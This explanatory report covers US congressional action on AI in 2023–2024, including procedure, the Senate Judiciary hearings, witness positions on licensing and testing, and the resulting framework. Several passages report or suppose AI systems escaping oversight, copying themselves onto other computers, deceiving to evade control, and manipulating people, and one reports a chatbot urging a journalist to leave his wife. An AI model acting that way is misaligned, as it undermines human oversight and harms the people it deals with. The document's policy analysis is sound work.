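# The US Congress and AI, 2023–2024: from the Senate hearings on licensing to an agenda centered on innovation

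## How Congress makes law, and where AI stood in early 2023

The 118th United States Congress sat from January 2023 to January 2025, the first two years in which AI chatbots were in wide public use. On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government consider licensing. Under such a rule, a company would need a government permit to develop or release certain AI models, and the government could withdraw that permit. By December 2024 Congress had passed no such law. The two main AI reports by its members, one from each chamber, gave priority to research funding, wider use of AI and existing regulators. Much of what happened to the proposals in between depended on congressional procedure.

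### The route of a bill

A member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces a bill, and most bills get no further than a committee. In the House, the Speaker sends a bill to every committee with authority over some part of it. The Senate nearly always sends a bill to a single committee, chosen by the bill's main subject. The Congressional Research Service, in *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), notes that committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, so the chair's choice of which ones to take up is decisive. The chair may call a hearing, where members question invited witnesses, but a bill can advance without one. The key step is the markup, where committee members vote on amendments and then decide, by majority, whether to send the bill to the full chamber.

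AI had no committee of its own. In the Senate, the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held a hearing on AI's risks and opportunities on March 8, 2023, a Commerce subcommittee held one on transparency later that year, and the Judiciary Committee had held five AI hearings by July 25, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). Altman spoke to Judiciary's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Blumenthal and Hawley could draw attention to an idea and draft a bill, but only a full committee could send it to the floor, and several committee chairs could claim jurisdiction over AI.

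A simple majority of the Senate cannot end debate on a bill. Opponents can filibuster, which means they keep talking or threaten to, and supporters then need cloture, a vote to limit debate that takes three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 senators. Cloture is also slow. The vote comes two session days after supporters file the motion, up to 30 hours of further consideration can follow, and the majority leader may have to go through this once to bring the bill up and again to finish it. Senators therefore do much of their business by unanimous consent, which can bring up and pass a bill in minutes unless even one senator objects. A senator can place a "hold" on a bill by telling the leadership in advance that they will object, and the leader will often then not ask for consent.

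The House majority controls its floor more firmly than the Senate majority does. Its leaders bring up most bills under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, and requires a two-thirds vote for passage. For contested bills, the Rules Committee, where the majority party has nine of the 13 seats, writes special terms, and a simple majority is then enough. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A bill that has not become law when the two-year Congress ends dies, and its sponsors have to start again.

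Congress creates programs and funds them in separate steps. An authorization creates or permits a program, often with a figure for what Congress may spend on it. An appropriation provides the money, usually for a single year. Congress can therefore authorize an AI research program and never fund it. An agency can also use its existing powers to set up an office without a statute specifically creating it. Such an office depends on each year's appropriation and on the wishes of whoever is president.

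Because floor time is short, sponsors of smaller bills try to attach them to a must-pass bill. This is usually the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy law that Congress passes every year, or one of the stopgap spending bills that keep agencies open. Senate rules make this easier because, in most circumstances, amendments don't have to relate to the bill's subject. House rules are stricter, though the Rules Committee can waive them. Party leaders and a few committee chairs negotiate the final package, largely in private, and can easily leave out any item that one of them strongly dislikes.

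### A divided Congress

Republicans held the House and Democrats the Senate, both by narrow margins. The Congressional Research Service, in *Membership of the 118th Congress* (2024), counted 222 Republicans, 212 Democrats and one vacant House seat on January 3, 2023. The Senate had 49 Republicans, 48 Democrats and three independents on the Democratic side, which gave Democrats a 51 to 49 majority. The margins had hardly changed by December 2024, when the House had 220 Republicans, 211 Democrats and four vacancies. The Senate was still 51 to 49, although one Democrat had become an independent. Chuck Schumer of New York led the Senate majority. Kevin McCarthy was Speaker of the House until October 2023, and Mike Johnson after him. President Joe Biden, a Democrat, could veto bills.

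With 51 votes, Senate Democrats needed at least nine Republicans to reach 60. In the House, Republican leaders decided what came to a vote. Neither party could pass an AI law over the other's opposition, and a licensing law would have needed a Republican Speaker willing to schedule it. The same limits applied to every other AI bill, including those on faked images or privacy, so measures with little opposition had a better chance of passing.

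### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Congress had little time to form a view. Hawley said at the May hearing that the subcommittee could not have held it a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023).

Two public appeals brought the gravest risks of AI to legislators' attention. On March 22 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts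 were to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The signatories also asked policymakers for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research. No general pause followed, but ideas from this list reappeared in proposals before Congress.

The second appeal came on May 30, two weeks after Altman's testimony, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No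 leader from Meta had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement made the concern hard to dismiss as fringe, but it proposed no policy for legislators to draft into a bill. Both supporters of licensing and people who wanted only more research could sign it.

The senators' most visible motive for acting on AI was Congress's earlier failure to regulate social media. "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," Blumenthal said on May 16, and he argued that it now had an obligation to act on AI before the threats became real. Gizmodo's *Congress Tries to Avoid a Repeat of Failing to Regulate Social Media* reported that Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, was among the others who made the same criticism of their colleagues. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said that it had just approved four bills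 on the abuse of children online, a problem that had gone almost two decades without attention. He also cautioned that the Senate's founders had meant it to slow things down.

Members saw this comparison as a reason to act early, but the harms they had in mind were mostly those of social media, such as content that exploits children, misinformation and the loss of privacy. A senator could fully accept the comparison without considering engineered pathogens.

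### Catastrophic risk and the other harms

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI contributes to mass death or a lasting loss of human control, for example through engineered pathogens or systems that escape oversight. It was one of many concerns about AI. In his opening remarks on May 16, Blumenthal named disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women, impersonation fraud and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people), and said that perhaps his biggest nightmare was the loss of millions of jobs. The law firm Akin Gump's memorandum for that day, *Congressional AI Hearing Summaries* (2023), listed the committee's concerns as intellectual property, disinformation, consumer privacy, and economic and job security.

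Many of these harms had already happened by 2023. A person whose voice a fraudster had cloned, or a tenant rejected by a biased program, could complain to an agency or go to court, and Congress could extend existing law on fraud, discrimination and copyright. Large job losses were still a forecast, but Congress could expect to see them coming in the employment figures and could respond with money and retraining.

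Members of Congress could not point to victims of an AI catastrophe, so they had to rely on the predictions of experts, who disagreed. A fine or a lawsuit after a catastrophe would also be of little use, so policies to prevent one act early and apply to the model itself. They include licensing and pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behavior before its release. Such rules fall mainly on the few companies that build frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Deepfakes and biased hiring are better suited to rules about particular uses, which existing regulators can often enforce.

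The boundary between catastrophic risks and other harms from AI is not sharp. An AI-assisted cyberattack could be a nuisance or a disaster, and the signatories of the pause letter worried about propaganda and lost jobs in the same paragraph as loss of control over civilization. Senators also grouped the two together. "The dangers are not just extinction, but the loss of jobs," Blumenthal said in July (*Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). A member could therefore vote for a bill against deepfakes and fairly claim to have acted on the dangers of AI without reducing catastrophic risk.

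### What the executive branch did meanwhile

On July 21, 2023, Biden announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had made voluntary commitments on safety. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight. The companies promised to have insiders and outside experts test their models for dangerous behavior, known as red-teaming, with attention to biological and chemical weapons, hacking and the ability of a model to copy itself. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to develop ways for users to recognize AI-generated sound and images. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only future ones more powerful overall than GPT-4 and everything else then on the market. The document names no inspector or penalty. The administration presented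 the commitments as a stopgap until Congress acted. The companies meant them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and Biden said that day that managing the risk would take "some new laws, regulations, and oversight", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined on September 12.

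Biden went further on October 30 with Executive Order 14110. An executive order directs federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress, but it can rest only on powers that the president already has. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 actions for over 50 federal bodies, on subjects from visas for AI specialists to civil rights. The part relevant to catastrophic risk concerns "dual-use foundation models", which the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines as large, broadly capable models that perform, or that someone could easily modify to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten security. Its examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons,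 automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The Commerce Department was to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry's role in national defense, to make developers report their training plans, their protection of model weights and their red-teaming results. Until the department set its own criteria, this applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Harris and Jaikaran noted that most models then in use fell below the general threshold. The reporting rule was well short of licensing, because it required a company to disclose alarming test results but did not stop it from releasing the model. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and a second order that month (Federal Register, 2025) directed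 officials to review everything agencies had done under it.

Two days after Biden signed the order, during an international AI summit in Britain, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced a U.S. AI Safety Institute inside its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute was to lead the government's evaluation of the most advanced models, help develop standards for testing them, and give researchers places to study new risks. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director. The announcement gave the institute no power to require a test or hold back a model's release. No statute established it, so a later administration could redirect or close it without asking Congress. In 2024, its supporters in both chambers tried to write it into law.

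### Timeline, May 2023 to December 2024

- May 16, 2023: Altman testifies before Blumenthal's subcommittee.
- May 30, 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes the statement on extinction risk.
- July 21, 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House. Blumenthal's subcommittee holds its second AI hearing four days later.
- September 12, 2023: Eight more companies join the commitments, and the subcommittee meets again, this time on legislation.
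- September 13, 2023: Schumer opens the first of nine AI Insight Forums, closed meetings between senators and invited experts. The last takes place in December.
- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- November 1, 2023: The Commerce Department announces the AI Safety Institute.
- May 2024: Schumer and three other senators, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, publish a roadmap for AI policy.
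- September 17, 2024: Former employees of AI companies testify before Blumenthal's subcommittee, in a hearing that Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, recorded.
- November 5, 2024: Trump wins the presidency, and Republicans win control of the next Senate.
- December 2024: The House task force on AI publishes its report, while party leaders settle the last must-pass bills of the Congress.

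## The 2023 Senate Judiciary hearings

Blumenthal and Hawley held three AI hearings in 2023, on May 16, July 25 and September 12. Three witnesses testified under oath at each hearing, and the nine included four professors and five company executives. Only two of the executives, Altman and Brad Smith of Microsoft, plainly asked for licensing. IBM's witness wanted rules for particular uses of AI, the head of Anthropic wanted mandatory tests, and Nvidia's chief scientist acknowledged that licenses might make sense in some high-risk fields.

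### May 16: OpenAI, IBM and Gary Marcus

Blumenthal opened the first hearing by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software trained on his Senate speeches had cloned his voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. He asked his colleagues to imagine the same voice endorsing Ukraine's surrender. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the session ran almost three hours.

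Altman told the senators that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, but that stronger models would need government intervention. He suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific rules, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the license away. Models would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities before release, such as copying themselves and escaping onto outside computers. Auditors independent of both the company and the agency would check the results.

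Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pointed out that any law would have to define what it regulated. Altman said the easiest threshold to set was the amount of computing that goes into a model, although the figure would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities and, when pressed, named two: the ability to manipulate a person's beliefs or behavior, and the ability to help create new biological agents. Under his proposal, startups, individual researchers and open-source developers, who publish their software for anyone to use, would face lighter rules.

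Altman also told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted licensing for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly everything, and not for what models could do at the time. These answers are hard to reconcile, because a threshold based on persuasion might have covered products already on the market. Earlier that morning, Altman had told Hawley that the power of "these models" to persuade and manipulate was among his greatest concerns.

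Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, the full committee's senior Republican, made a simpler case for licensing than Altman had. He pointed to statutes, lawsuits and agencies as the three ways consumers are protected from dangerous products. Nobody can build a nuclear power plant, he said, without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also governs how to build one. Altman agreed that AI tools like his should need a license too. He also agreed that an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress" should oversee them and be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its license. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, later returned to the nuclear comparison, and Altman called it a great analogy.

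Testimony by the computer scientist Stuart Russell at the July hearing showed a weakness in the comparison with nuclear regulation. Nuclear regulators once required designers to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, he said, and the figure had since risen to 10 million. They could tighten the standard because engineers understood the materials and the designs, whereas the corresponding understanding of AI was at a very early stage. An AI regulator could therefore have been given the nuclear commission's powers long before it could measure risk as reliably.

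Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry, wanted a larger government role than Altman did. He proposed a cabinet-level organization because, he argued, the risks were numerous, the field moved fast, and existing agencies would each act separately. For the most widely used systems, he favored a process similar to the approval of new drugs. Before offering a product to 100 million people, a company would have to make a "safety case", an argument to outside scientists that the benefits exceed the harms. The agency would monitor the product after release and could order its withdrawal. Marcus also wanted an international body and public funding for safety research. He described the danger of persuasive falsehoods on a huge scale in the most detail, and he thought they threatened democracy.

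Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed with both men about what to regulate. She asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for the deployment of AI in specific uses, with the strictest rules for the riskiest ones. Companies would tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, and for high-risk uses they would have to assess its effects and test it for bias. When Graham asked whether the country needed an agency to regulate the technology, she answered, "I don't think so." He then asked whether companies should need a license to produce such tools, and she said, "some of them, potentially, yes."

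Montgomery's reason was that existing regulators had already said they could act in their own fields, and she did not want to delay action on present harms while Congress designed something new. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, objected that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Hirono made the more basic objection that the same tool can write a joke or help to commit election fraud, so a regulator who looks only at uses has to catch each harmful one separately. Montgomery's tone softened a little under friendlier questioning from Booker, but IBM's position hardly changed. When he asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble agency to monitor AI, she said, "Oh, absolutely." But when he asked her to encourage Congress to create one, she urged it only to acquire the skills and resources to regulate uses of the technology and to understand emerging risks.

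At the session, Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Blumenthal said this effect was his own biggest nightmare and asked what Altman's was. Altman did not correct the misreading. He said he expected AI to eliminate some jobs and create better ones, and he advised the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature".

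Marcus pointed out that Altman had never answered the question about his worst fear, and that it was probably not employment. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many different ways. "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he said. He did not mention pathogens, cyberattacks or escaped systems. Blumenthal thanked him and turned to Hawley, who asked about elections. Altman mentioned self-copying models and biological agents later, in his answers to Kennedy and Ossoff, but only as items in a list of tests and thresholds.

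Several participants already had doubts about a regulator, though these did not amount to a rejection of licensing. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which rules look strict but mainly keep small competitors out. Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that agencies in Washington usually ended up under the control of the companies they were supposed to regulate, and he made clear from the start that he preferred to let injured people sue. Marcus replied that a lawsuit could take a decade or more. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor and state attorney general, said that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise.

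A pause in AI development had hardly any support at the hearing, and Booker said that "nobody's pausing." Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he preferred safety standards to a pause of a set length. Even Marcus, who had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, said that he had taken it "spiritually, not literally" and cared most about stopping mass deployment without outside review.

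### July 25: Anthropic, Bengio and Russell

Ten weeks later, Blumenthal sounded different. He opened by warning of machines that escape control, copy themselves or create "pandemic-grade viruses", and said he had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency, which he wanted to research countermeasures as well as write rules. He listed licenses for companies engaged in high-risk AI development among the standards on which he saw agreement forming. He dismissed AI companies' voluntary commitments, then four days old, as unspecific and unenforceable. The transcript, published under the same main title as the first (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024)), contains the fullest discussion of catastrophic risk of the three hearings.

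Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described bias, privacy and misinformation as present problems and said fully autonomous systems might threaten humanity in the long term. His opening statement focused on the period in between. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months to study whether AI could help someone misuse biology. Amodei said some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people cannot find through Google or in textbooks, which helps protect the public. He said current AI tools could fill in some of those steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued, he saw a substantial risk that AI systems would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years, allowing many more people to carry out large-scale attacks.

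Amodei made three recommendations:

- The United States should secure the AI supply chain, from the equipment for making chips to the finished models on company servers. This would keep the technology from hostile users and preserve the country's lead, so that it could afford strict rules at home.
- New models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before any public release. Outside testers and the government's national security experts would run some of them.
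- Congress should fund research on measurement, through NIST and a proposed national resource for AI researchers, because testers could not yet find all of a model's bad behaviors before its wide release.

Amodei's biological warning was a forecast, which he called an extrapolation. He gave the senators no test scores, but said that Anthropic had briefed a number of officials, all of whom found the results disquieting. The forecast also came from a company that was selling such models. But it was specific enough to act on, and Altman had given the senators nothing comparable in May. Amodei named a danger, a mechanism and a time frame, and near the end of the hearing he told Hawley that restraints needed to be in place by 2025 or 2026, perhaps even 2024.

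Amodei proposed that models pass tests before release, but he did not ask for a license or a new agency. He was "very agnostic" about whether a new body or existing ones ran the tests, as long as it happened fast. Such a rule would still work much like a permit, and he spoke of "prior restraint". It would apply at release, while Altman's proposal also covered development. Both proposals depended on measuring the danger. If nobody could do that, Amodei said, the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp". Blumenthal brought up a company that had apparently used graduate students for biological testing where Anthropic had used leading experts. Amodei declined to criticize anyone but agreed that the level of expertise had to be very high. He wanted the required tests to change as people learned which ones failed.

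Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, explicitly called for licensing developers of powerful AI systems, whether individuals or organizations. Licensed developers would have standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm, and would have to admit independent auditors. Bengio said that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could come within a few years or decades. He feared both malicious users and systems that developed goals of their own. Because some people would ignore any rule, he wanted secure laboratories in several allied countries to work on defenses against rogue AI. He said good regulation might reduce the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". He did not explain how he reached that number, which is best read as a sign of how much he thought regulation could achieve.

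Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had spent most of a decade on the problem of control, which he described as how people can keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. He supported outside testing, licensing and a national agency, and also proposed four rules. People would have a right to know whether they were dealing with a machine. No algorithm would be allowed to decide to kill a human being. Developers would have to build in a kill switch that shut a system down if it broke into other computers or copied itself. The government would recall any system that broke the rules, with violations ranging from defaming a real person to helping terrorists build a biological weapon.

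Russell expected the recall rule to change how companies spend their money. By his figures, about $10 billion a month was going into AGI startups, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, so no agency could match that spending. A company that had to keep its product off the market until it could show that the violation would never recur might go out of business, so it would have a strong reason to learn how its systems worked or to build ones it could understand. Russell said it would be "no excuse" for developers to protest that this was too hard for current chatbots, which have no notion of truth.

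A practical limit on recalls came up when Blumenthal asked about open-source models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it or cut off a user. Once the company releases the model for anyone to download, Amodei said, "It's entirely out of your hands." Bengio wanted the government to define which models were too dangerous to release this way. Russell suggested that whoever publishes a dangerous model should share the liability for its misuse. All three accepted emergency shutdowns and recalls in principle, and they nodded when Blumenthal asked whether companies should have to report serious failures.

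The senators were slow to take up the biological warning. Blumenthal spent his first round of questions on threats to the 2024 election. Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, and said that control of AI by one, two or three corporations was "the true nightmare". Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about election fakes and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked about privacy and country musicians. Blumenthal did not ask about superhuman AI and defenses against it until the second round. In his own second round, Hawley asked about Chinese components, a possible invasion of Taiwan, where many of the world's chips are made, and OpenAI's low-paid contractors in Kenya. The dependence on Taiwan bore on Amodei's first recommendation. None of Hawley's questions was about engineered pathogens, though late in the hearing he asked each witness for one or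 two things that Congress should do right away. Amodei repeated his call for tests, Russell asked for an agency and the removal of systems that break the rules, and Bengio asked for as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable.

### September 12: Microsoft, Nvidia and Woodrow Hartzog

By the third hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley had circulated a legislative framework that included licensing, and they asked the witnesses to respond to it. Blumenthal told his colleagues that there would be regulation and that "The only question is, how soon and what?", according to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025). He also recalled asking Altman about his greatest fear and repeated that his own nightmare was mass unemployment, but he did not say how Altman had answered.

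Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, gave the framework the strongest endorsement of any executive at the three hearings. He asked Congress to require licenses "for advanced AI models and uses in high-risk scenarios" and to create an independent agency with real oversight. No company could offer such a model without a license, just as nobody may drive a car without one. Smith did not think one agency could do everything. The Food and Drug Administration, he thought, should continue to approve drugs, for example, and would have to learn to assess AI itself. He also wanted emergency brakes on any AI system that ran critical infrastructure, such as the power grid or the water supply, and compared them to the circuit breakers in every house.

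William Dally, chief scientist of Nvidia, whose chips companies use to train AI models, was much less supportive of licensing. He said that existing laws already covered many uses of AI. He thought AI services in high-risk fields might sometimes need stricter licensing and certification, while other uses might need less. His position was close to IBM's, because licensing would depend on how AI was used rather than how capable the model was. Dally was also the first witness to reject the idea of runaway AI outright, saying that "uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction, not reality."

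Dally added that people would always decide how much power to hand over to AI. Blumenthal objected that science fiction "has a way of coming true" and asked how to prevent that. Dally replied that an AI model is a program that takes an input and produces an output, and that it can cause harm only if someone connects the output to something harmful. He said that for any critical task, people can place a human between the model and the consequences.

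Dally was describing a choice that people could make, and witnesses at the earlier hearings had given evidence that some would choose otherwise. Marcus told the senators in May that he was frightened by Auto-GPT, open-source software that let chatbots act on the internet. Amodei said in July that such systems were not yet effective or especially dangerous but showed where the technology was going. Whether Dally was right therefore depended less on how software works than on whether companies and hobbyists would keep a person in charge when it was cheaper or more convenient not to. Russell had also said that nobody knew what objectives language models picked up in training, a problem that Dally's statement did not address.

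Dally and Amodei also disagreed about whether the chip supply gave the government a way to control AI. Amodei saw bottlenecks in the supply that could help keep AI from dangerous users. Dally said that no nation or company controlled "a chokepoint to AI development". His employer, Nvidia, sold the chips and so had a direct interest in the question.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought much of the discussion was about half measures, such as transparency, efforts to reduce bias, and ethical principles. Audits, assessments and certifications were necessary, he said, but companies turned them into box-checking without changing their business. He wanted lawmakers to regulate how companies design AI systems and to impose duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality toward the people whose data they use. He would forbid some practices, including emotion recognition, predictive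 policing and scanning faces in public places. His criticism applied to weak testing rules of any kind. But the danger he had in mind was the abuse of power by those who own and use AI, and his bans would have done little to stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen.

### Where the nine witnesses stood

The table lists what each witness asked for or accepted in an opening statement and in answers to senators. For the September witnesses, "no position stated" means that the witness stated no position in the opening statement.

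| Witness | License | New agency | Mandatory testing | Main risk named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI (May) | Yes, above a capability threshold | Yes | Yes, with independent audits | "Significant harm to the world"; manipulation of voters |
| Gary Marcus, New York University (May) | Yes, similar to drug approval | Yes, at cabinet level | Yes, before mass release | Persuasive falsehoods on a huge scale |
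| Christina Montgomery, IBM (May) | "Some of them, potentially" | No, then open to the idea | Impact assessments for high-risk uses | Misinformation and bias |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (July) | Did not ask for one | No preference | Yes, before any public release | Biological attacks within two to three years |
| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal (July) | Yes | Yes, a single one | Yes, with independent audits | Loss of control over superhuman AI |
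| Stuart Russell, UC Berkeley (July) | Yes | Yes | Yes, by third parties | Loss of control over AI |
| Brad Smith, Microsoft (September) | Yes, for advanced models and high-risk uses | Yes, independent | No position stated | AI running critical infrastructure; foreign disinformation |
| William Dally, Nvidia (September) | Possibly, in high-risk sectors | No position stated | No position stated | Election deepfakes |
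| Woodrow Hartzog, Boston University (September) | No position stated | No position stated | Audits necessary but not enough | Abuse of power by owners and users of AI |

The impression that the whole industry had asked for licensing formed early. At the May hearing, Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the senators to "plead with us to regulate them", and he counted IBM among those now doing so. That day Akin Gump (2023) told its clients that "witnesses" had advocated licensing and transparency requirements, which was true of Altman and Marcus but hardly of IBM's Montgomery. After the July hearing, Crowell & Moring highlighted the "bipartisan unanimity" on regulating AI, but Blumenthal had used those words about the need for federal guidance, a much weaker idea than licensing.

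The two executives who clearly endorsed licensing came from allied companies, OpenAI and Microsoft. Hawley noted in July that Microsoft's reported stake in OpenAI approached 49 percent. Among people who did not run AI companies, the firmest support came from three of the professors. Their support made the proposal respectable, but the industry was not united behind a bill, and Altman later changed his position.

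### Attendance and subjects

Thirteen senators attended in May, and all asked questions. Four of them (Durbin, Graham, Booker and Welch) did not belong to the subcommittee. Five senators attended in July, and all but Ossoff spoke. Seven attended in September. Travel probably explains part of the drop in July, since Blumenthal said that many senators were flying back that day and that his own plane had landed less than an hour before. Graham, Hirono and Welch, who had all discussed licensing with the witnesses in May, were absent in July when Amodei gave his warning.

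Measured roughly by the length of exchanges in the transcript, catastrophic risk took up about a twentieth of the May hearing, and less than a tenth if the argument over a pause is included. Privacy, jobs, and copyright and payment for news each received about as much attention as catastrophic risk, and elections and manipulation perhaps twice as much. The largest share went to the design of regulation: agencies, licenses, international bodies and liability. Near the end, Marcus remarked that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman thought it was appropriate to have spent most of the time on current risks, but asked for time on more capable systems as well.

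Catastrophic risk took up about a third of the July session, because of the witnesses' opening statements and Blumenthal's later questions on rogue AI, testing and open-source models. Elections took up a little over a tenth, and copyright, privacy and labor together took up about the same share.

In September the share fell back, probably to 5% or less. In the first round of questions, only Blumenthal's exchange with Dally dealt with uncontrolled AI. Hirono asked about foreign disinformation after the Maui wildfires, Klobuchar about election fakes and local newspapers, and Hawley about children's data. *Oversight of AI* (2023), a summary by the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group, lists the day's subjects as oversight, content authentication, children's safety, national security, the workforce, competition and intellectual property. The list omits biological weapons and loss of control, although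 national security could include them.

Despite these proportions, the senators did not ignore the warnings. Blumenthal took them seriously enough to change his account of the danger between May and July. But most members arrived with their own concerns, from musicians in Tennessee to elections in Minnesota, and several were promoting their own bills. A witness had about five minutes to introduce a new danger, and the senators then chose what to ask about.

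### What a hearing can do

Hearings gave Blumenthal and Hawley a public, sworn record of what companies would accept. Senators could also follow up in writing, as Durbin, Blumenthal, Kennedy and Thom Tillis did with Altman after the May session. *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2023) announced that the September witnesses would "help us shape legislation", and Blumenthal described all three sessions as serving that purpose. He hoped for a law by the end of the year. To build a coalition, he said, he and Hawley had to share the information their colleagues needed.

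Hearings produce no binding text, and witnesses can decline to make commitments. In September, Hawley asked Smith to commit on the spot to raising the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot from 13 to 18, citing a *New York Times* journalist whom the chatbot had urged to leave his wife. Smith replied that the company had fixed the fault by the next day, that an eighth grader might want help with algebra, and that he would talk to his staff about the right age. He said he was not asking for trust, and that this was why the senators' framework included a licensing obligation. Hawley replied that there was currently no such obligation.

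In July, Hawley said that the Senate talked a great deal about large technology companies but had made "absolutely zero movement" toward bringing serious legislation to the floor. He blamed the leaders of both parties. By then, he and Blumenthal had introduced one AI bill together, which would deny AI companies the legal shield that protects online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post.

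Kennedy had asked Altman in May for specific rules and received them, but in September he said most senators knew little more about AI than that it might make life better if it did not make life worse first. He said they were "not nearly ready" to write a bill that looked as if somebody had designed it on purpose, and he expected baby steps. He and the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz proposed one such step, which would give consumers the right to know when a "robot" had produced what they were seeing and who owned the robot.

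## The licensing proposal and its rivals

Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, which the witnesses discussed on September 12, 2023, was a one-page list of aims for a future law. Licensing was the first of its five parts. Over the next 15 months, other senators proposed two different designs. John Thune and Amy Klobuchar wanted companies to certify their own systems. A group led by Mitt Romney wanted the government to review only the most powerful models, and only for the risk that they might aid biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks.

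### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The witnesses had disagreed over whether to regulate what a model can do or how people use it, and the two senators proposed to regulate both.

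A company seeking a license would have to give the body information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and would cooperate with other enforcers. Congress would consider giving state attorneys general the same enforcement powers. The body would also report on technical developments and on AI's economic effects, including on jobs. To address fears of regulatory capture, the senators proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff.

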